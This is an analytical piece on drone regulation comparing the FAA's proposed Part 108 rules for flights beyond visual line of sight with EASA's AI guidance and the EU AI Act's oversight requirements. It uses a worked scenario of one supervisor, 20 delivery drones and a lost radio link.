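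The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs that replace the pilot's. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the rules. Flight coordinators watch the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Neither job requires a pilot certificate. According to Pilot Institute, a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with each model of drone, then five hours every 12 months to stay current. Coordinators could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

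A coordinator can learn a display in five hours but is unlikely to see rare faults in that time. If a drone model loses its radio link once in 200 flight hours, a coordinator who has watched one drone for five hours has about a 2.5 per cent chance of having seen it happen. Training would have to include simulated failures.

Some flights might not have a coordinator. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the proposal as requiring companies to designate coordinators "as needed", but Pilot Institute treats the role as mandatory. This matters because a supervisor who manages training and compliance may not be watching any drone.

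The coordinator's controls would be deliberately limited, a design the FAA calls "simplified user interaction". She would give high-level commands through the drone's automation without controlling its flight directly (DLA Piper, 2025). For example, she might order a drone to turn back or land, but she would have no stick to steer it around a crane. The drone itself has to stay stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure. This human-on-the-loop arrangement depends on the software being able to carry out her order.

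### How many drones per person?

The proposed Part 108 would not set a single limit on the number of drones per coordinator. Companies could not assign coordinators more drones than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal. Pilot Institute reports that the manufacturer's manual would have to state the ratio of drones to coordinators. The FAA says it would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

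The limits on fleet size don't determine how many coordinators a company needs. A delivery company with a permit, the simpler form of approval, could have up to 100 active drones. A company with a larger fleet would need an operating certificate and would be under closer FAA oversight.

The most valuable part of this scheme is its inclusion of "emergency conditions", because a fan-out estimate covers only average conditions. The weak part is the manual, because a manufacturer can sell more drones if each customer needs fewer staff, and so has a reason to publish a high ratio. Unless the FAA asks for trials in which ordinary coordinators deal with simultaneous failures, the published ratio may reflect what the software can do more than how many drones a person can supervise.

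### From the pilot to the company

Part 108 would move legal responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation, a shift that *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) also identifies. The accidents at Nogales and Orlando support this change, since the organisations were better placed than the pilots to prevent them. A company that is legally responsible for its staffing also has less reason to assign one person too many drones.

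An individual may still be blamed for an accident. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA's description of the supervisor as "the final authority" on the safe operation of all the company's drones. The supervisor can fairly answer for training and procedures, but hardly for a collision that developed in ten seconds while someone else was monitoring the drone. The company must also record the names of the staff assigned to each flight. Investigators need those names, but they also make it easy to blame the coordinator on duty. The log would be fairer if it also showed how many drones the coordinator was overseeing.

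### No final rule yet

Part 108 is still a proposal. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication to finish the rule, which set a deadline of 7 December 2026. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final version since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the deadline, and the review was still under way on 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Part 107 and its waivers therefore remain in force, and the supervisor and coordinator roles could still change before the FAA publishes the final text.

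In January 2026 the FAA (2026) reopened public comments for 14 days on only two topics, right of way and electronic conspicuity (equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position). This is the clearest sign that the agency is reconsidering how drones should operate around other aircraft.

### Pilots who would have to give way

Drones must currently yield to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, they would still yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, and to all aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded places. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone.

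As Pilot Institute describes the proposal, only drones flying over the most densely populated areas would need equipment to automatically detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position. A drone can't give way to an aircraft it hasn't detected, so the FAA would transfer that duty to the other aircraft's pilot, who may be no better able to carry it out. A pilot spraying crops at 60 metres per second who first notices a hovering drone 300 metres ahead has five seconds to recognise it, decide what to do and turn. If she never sees the drone, she breaks the rule despite having no way to follow it.

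Pilots' groups objected strongly to the proposal. Daleo reported in *Flying* magazine that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association, among others, feared it would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Its members face the greatest risk because they spray at the same heights as drones make deliveries.

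Some of the drone industry agrees with them. DroneUp, a drone company, opposed giving drones priority and wanted all crewed aircraft to carry broadcasting equipment instead. That equipment would protect both sides better than a duty to spot small drones, though aircraft owners would have to pay for it and it can fail. The FAA responded mainly by reopening the comments. Ryan also reported before the deadline that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had since found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

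### Operators who want to keep manual control

DroneUp also "unequivocally" opposed removing the remote pilot. It argued that "flight coordinator" was an ambiguous title that fell short of established safety jobs. Although the looser standard would save the company money, it asked for, at a minimum, training comparable to that of specialists in air-ambulance control centres.

According to DLA Piper's summary of the formal comments, industry groups and many operators objected that the proposal's limited controls would effectively rule out direct piloting. *Part 108*, a set of suggested comments from the drone training company Drone U, recommends that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for "degraded conditions".

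Earlier incidents support arguments both for and against letting coordinators steer drones manually. The Notre Dame drone climbed far too high because of a slightly misplaced throttle stick, a mistake that a coordinator without a stick can't make. Steering a drone out of sight also means relying on video that may arrive late, and a coordinator who steers one of her 20 drones stops watching the other 19. But an order to return home works only if the drone can estimate its position reasonably well. If its position sensor fails near a bridge, a trained person with live video might save it when the automation can't.

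The objection is therefore much stronger for a crew inspecting a bridge with one drone than for a delivery company with hundreds. The FAA could allow manual control where each drone has its own trained pilot and prohibit it where nobody would have time to use it.

Companies that already fly drones out of sight under Part 107 waivers also complained that the proposal would end new waivers of this kind without a clear path to Part 108. They asked the FAA to recognise their safety records. The FAA normally answers objections in detail when it publishes a final rule. Until then, its answer on the pilot's role is still its original argument that human intervention matters less as drones become more autonomous.

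### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the relationship between the person and the software. Its Concept Paper on AI, a guidance document with several issues, sets out three levels, the second of which includes two kinds of teamwork.

| Level | What the AI does | Example with delivery drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Helps a person perceive or decide | It suggests a landing site, and the supervisor gives the order |
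| 2: cooperation | Carries out its share of a fixed division of tasks | She orders a landing, and it chooses the approach and lands |
| 2: collaboration | Works with a person towards a shared goal and can change who does what | It proposes new routes around a storm, she rejects one, and it replans |
| 3: advanced automation | Acts with the person remote or absent | It chooses a site and lands without asking |

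Collaboration is close to what Cleland-Huang and colleagues mean by teaming, and it has the most demanding requirements. In the 2024 issue of the Concept Paper, EASA expects software at this level to support shared situation awareness, propose a better solution, with reasons, when it has one, and comply if the person rejects it. Explanations must be clear, arrive in time to be useful, and help the person judge whether the output is appropriate. More detail must be available on request.

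"Rerouting because of weather" would probably be too little information for a supervisor of delivery drones. "Rerouting four drones because gusts at the river exceed their limit; two parcels will be late" gives her something to check. She might know that one of the parcels contains insulin. But a message like this for each of 20 drones would overwhelm her, so the requirement for timely explanations limits how much detail the software should provide unprompted.

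EASA has also moved over-reliance into its human-factors objectives, according to EASA slides from November 2025. It belongs there because human-factors engineers can change the display. Telling supervisors to stay alert does little if the display shows the same reassuring green symbol for reliable and doubtful positions.

### Europe's proposed rules for aviation AI

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn parts of this guidance into detailed specifications. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers assistance and human-AI teaming, with guidance on human factors, ethics and how to establish that the AI works as intended. The proposal is generic, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to fit it into the rules for each part of aviation. Under EASA's plan, this work would affect groups including drone manufacturers and amend rules including those for U-space, Europe's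 traffic-management system for drones.

In 2026 EASA also consulted on a third issue of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3, where the person may be remote or not present at all, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, which was used to train the drones in the airport-defence study. Much of the most autonomous drone software falls under these additions. The earlier guidance on teaming assumes that the person takes part in the work, so it offers little help when a drone's supervisor is looking at something else.

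### What the EU AI Act requires of drones

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI. The person overseeing a system needs to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to override it or bring it to a safe stop. The article applies only indirectly to most civil drones, although its requirements seem to fit delivery drones well.

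Where EU aviation law covers a drone's design and production, Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, applies to the drone's AI only indirectly, through aviation rules. Article 108 requires lawmakers to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write those rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. A drone manufacturer's duty of human oversight will therefore depend mainly on how EASA and the European Commission define it.

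This indirect route leaves the definition of a safe stop to aviation specialists, who are better placed to write one because switching off an aircraft in flight is not safe. It also causes delay, since the duty has no practical effect on these drones until the aviation rules include it.

Some drone software can still fall directly under the Act because of how it is used. For example, if police use software to identify people by their faces in a drone's video, that software can be high-risk in its own right. The Act does not apply to military drones at all.

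An amendment has also postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as the police example, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For a delivery drone, EASA's timetable matters more than either date.

### Twenty drones and one lost link

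Suppose one person is supervising a company's 20 delivery drones in flight, and one drone loses its radio link while carrying a parcel at 20 metres per second. It will travel 2.4 kilometres in the next two minutes while nobody can send it commands.

Part 107 rules out this flight, even with a waiver, if the company is paid to deliver other people's goods. US companies have instead made such deliveries under Part 135, the rules for smaller air carriers, with exemptions from requirements written for crewed aircraft. Under the Part 108 proposal, the company would need adequate communications coverage, a procedure for lost links and the FAA's approval for the area. The manufacturer's ratio would have to allow 20 drones per coordinator. When the link failed, the drone would follow the procedure, for instance by flying home, and continue to avoid aircraft that broadcast their positions. The coordinator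 could keep the other 19 drones out of its way, stop new launches and warn people at the landing site. The company would then report the lost communication to the FAA.

In Europe, a flight like this normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on an assessment of its risks. The company would have to persuade the authority that one person can handle 20 drones. EU law still treats that person as a remote pilot, whose job when a drone flies automatically is to monitor its course and remain able to intervene and change it at any time. She meets this definition for 19 of the drones, but she can no longer intervene with the twentieth, so its safety depends on the stored procedure, as it does in the United States.

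| | Part 107 (excludes paid delivery out of sight) | Part 108 proposal | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge of the flight | Remote pilot | Flight coordinator, under an operations supervisor | Remote pilot |
| 20 drones per person | Needs a waiver | Depends on the manufacturer's ratio, the company's assessment and FAA approval | Depends on the authorisation |
| Control over a drone with a working link | Can include manual steering | High-level commands | Must be able to change its course |
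| Drone without a link | Depends on the waiver and the drone's settings | Follows a required procedure | Follows a procedure assessed in advance |

EASA's levels matter only if AI makes some of the decisions. A fixed instruction to fly home is ordinary automation. But if the battery is too low for the return trip, learned software may have to choose a landing site from the camera picture. With a working link, it could propose a school field, and the supervisor could reject it because lessons finish in five minutes. If the link is lost, the software has to choose alone, so even if the company describes it as collaborative, it would in effect be operating at Level 3 during the most dangerous part of the flight.

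A better design would get the supervisor's judgement before the link fails. She could approve emergency landing sites along each route and mark the times when they are unsuitable, and the drone could store this list. Her knowledge of the town would then still be used when she can't reach the aircraft. The list would have to be accurate, and the people at those sites and any air traffic controllers involved would need to know about it. At Nogales, CBP had changed the stored route without telling the controllers.

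Losing contact with one drone is also an easy test for the supervisor. If a mobile-phone mast fails and eight of her 20 drones lose contact together, she has to keep the other 12 clear of them while working out where the eight will land. A company that has rehearsed only a single lost link has little basis for claiming that she can manage 20 drones in an emergency. Under either system, the regulator could ask the company to rehearse losing several links at once before approving that number.
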